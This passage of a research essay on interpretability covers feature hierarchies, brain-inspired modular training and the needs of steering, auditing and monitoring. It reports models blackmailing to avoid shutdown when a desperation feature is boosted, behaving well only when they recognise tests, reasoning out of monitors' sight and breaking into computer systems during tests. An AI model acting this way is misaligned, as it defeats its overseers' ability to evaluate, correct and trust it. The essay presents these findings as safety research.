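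The ineffective feature feeds later features that write colours as numerical codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A reader could predict both results from a label that distinguishes naming green from writing its numerical code, but neither from the label "green". The finer label is therefore better for predicting the effects of suppression, though someone who only wants to find text about colours might not need the extra detail.

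Pluralism rules out arguing that a brain-like decomposition must be right because it is the natural one, or that it must be wrong because another decomposition already works. The case for it has to rest on what it predicts about the network, and its resemblance to the brain adds nothing to that case.

### Building networks with brain-like modules

If networks are not organised like brains, engineers could try to build ones that are. A brain-like decomposition of such a network would be accurate because it matched the network's design.

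An early attempt was *Seeing Is Believing* (2023), in which Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training. This method gives each neuron a position, penalises strong connections over long distances, and periodically swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens the connections. The swaps help because ordinary training changes weights in small steps and so has trouble moving a neuron's whole function to a better position. A small network trained this way to compute several independent formulas separated into parts that were visible in a diagram.

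The penalty can reduce accuracy because training has to minimise it as well as the error, while the swaps only make the diagram easier to read. The experiments used small networks on simple tasks such as fitting formulas, modular arithmetic and recognising handwritten digits, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large language model.

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, divides the layers of an existing language model into four modules, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, each corresponding to a known brain network. Training starts with a small set of selected examples that gives each module its speciality, then continues on a larger, more general set. A router assigns each token to a module.

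The modules specialised. Removing one impaired the model most on tasks in that module's domain, and favouring one over another shifted the model's answers, for instance from logical towards social reasoning. The model also did better on reasoning benchmarks than comparable models without specialised modules. However, several modules take more memory than one, and someone has to choose the specialities and prepare examples of each.

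The benefits for interpretability are also limited. Knowing that a token went to the logic module narrows the search, but the computation inside that module is as hard to interpret as any other. The four modules are side by side, so the design is both brain-like and flat. A comparison with unspecialised models can show that specialisation helps, but not that the brain's way of dividing the work is the best one. To test that, researchers would have to train a comparison model with four equally sensible modules that match no brain network.

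Other modular designs are not based on the brain. A July 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes modular pretraining, which confines dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and dangerous applications) to particular modules. A developer can switch these modules on or off to control what the model knows. This division is useful because the developer has to decide which of this knowledge to make available. There is no reason to expect the brain to store dangerous knowledge separately, so modules modelled on it, such as one for logic or one for knowledge of the world, would contain both dangerous and harmless facts.

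### What steering needs

Steering means changing a model's activations to alter what it does. A hierarchy could make steering easier, because suppressing "animal" in a flat dictionary can require finding and changing hundreds of latents for particular animals. If the hierarchy reliably linked these latents to a general "animal" latent, software could adjust them all together.

How parent and child latents activate therefore matters as much as what the links between them mean. Grandien and colleagues advise someone exploring a dictionary to care most about whether its concepts are recognisable and sensibly ordered. Someone steering a model also needs parents and children to be active together, with consistent strengths. If an animal latent is inactive when the model processes text about dogs, turning it down will not change how the model handles that text.

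Steering also depends on links between features that a taxonomy does not include. A taxonomy would put both "green" features under "green", which would not help anyone choose between them. They differed in their effect on later features, which is a relation in a processing hierarchy.

Anthropic tested how much information about these later features helps. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group could change the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, to rank the features in each group. The score below is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

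| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| the same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| activating text, plus the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| all three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions scored barely better than guessing. Adding the later features helped more than adding the promoted words, but even the best score was far from perfect, and the sample was only ten groups.

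One of the groups does suggest a use for levels of generality. Three features looked relevant to the colour of a sapphire. On closer inspection, one seemed to represent colour in general, another represented red, green and blue as a set, and the third represented naming the colour blue. Only suppressing the third changed the answer. An accurate taxonomy that separated these levels would have helped.

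The researchers used the same method to study several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested these features in a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused. Strengthening one feature made it blackmail the person, but strengthening the others did not. Although all the features would fit under the heading "desperation", that one led to later features for acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it.

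### What auditing needs

Before releasing a model, developers audit it for problems, including some that nobody has anticipated. A hierarchy could help auditors navigate a decomposition, but one built from human categories would help least with the unanticipated problems, which auditors most need to find, because it would have no natural heading for a grouping nobody expected.

Auditors can do some of their work without a hierarchy of concepts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. The auditors subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They needed an accurate direction for this step,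 but they didn't need to know how it related to other concepts.

A newer method turns activations directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. This resembles an SAE, except that a passage of text replaces the list of latents.

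A text can be general or specific, mentioning a dog, an animal or both, without anyone first deciding how many entries the dictionary should have. The researchers used the method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. In a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it.

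The method's training doesn't directly reward explanations for being true or even readable, and fluent text can be convincing when it is wrong. This is less of a problem with a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Still, the results show that a useful audit doesn't require first arranging a model's features in a tree.

### What monitoring needs

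A monitor checks a model in use and flags possible problems. It needs a signal that is reliable for every form a problem can take, and absorption makes a general latent unreliable.

A hierarchical dictionary that keeps general latents intact is one solution, but there is a simpler one. In the example of soft absorption, a dog's activation was **a** + s**d**, and the animal latent fell from 0.85 to 0.40 as the dog feature grew stronger. A linear probe that takes the dot product with **a** instead gives

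**a** · (**a** + s**d**) = 1

for every value of s, because **a** and **d** are perpendicular. The probe needs no dictionary, so there is nothing to absorb. Its disadvantage is that someone has to know what to look for and collect examples of it.

Deciding what to do after an alarm requires more specific information. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with three mechanisms for concealing information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and directs them to emergency care. A general latent for concealment might fire on all three, but a developer would want to remove only the first. A link from the general case to the specific one would be useful here, and it should follow the difference between acceptable and unacceptable concealment, which brain recordings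 won't show.

These practical needs are now shaping the work of the largest interpretability teams. Google DeepMind's team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems it could help to solve directly. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction.

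Lindsey gives several reasons. Developers can often catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. And after models broke into real computer systems during tests, investigators needed to know why the models had done so.

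The change is a judgement about priorities, not evidence that a complete decomposition is impossible or that a hierarchical one would be wrong. But it means that a new kind of dictionary has to compete with simpler tools on practical tasks. Anthropic already monitors deployed models using methods that translate activations into text, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
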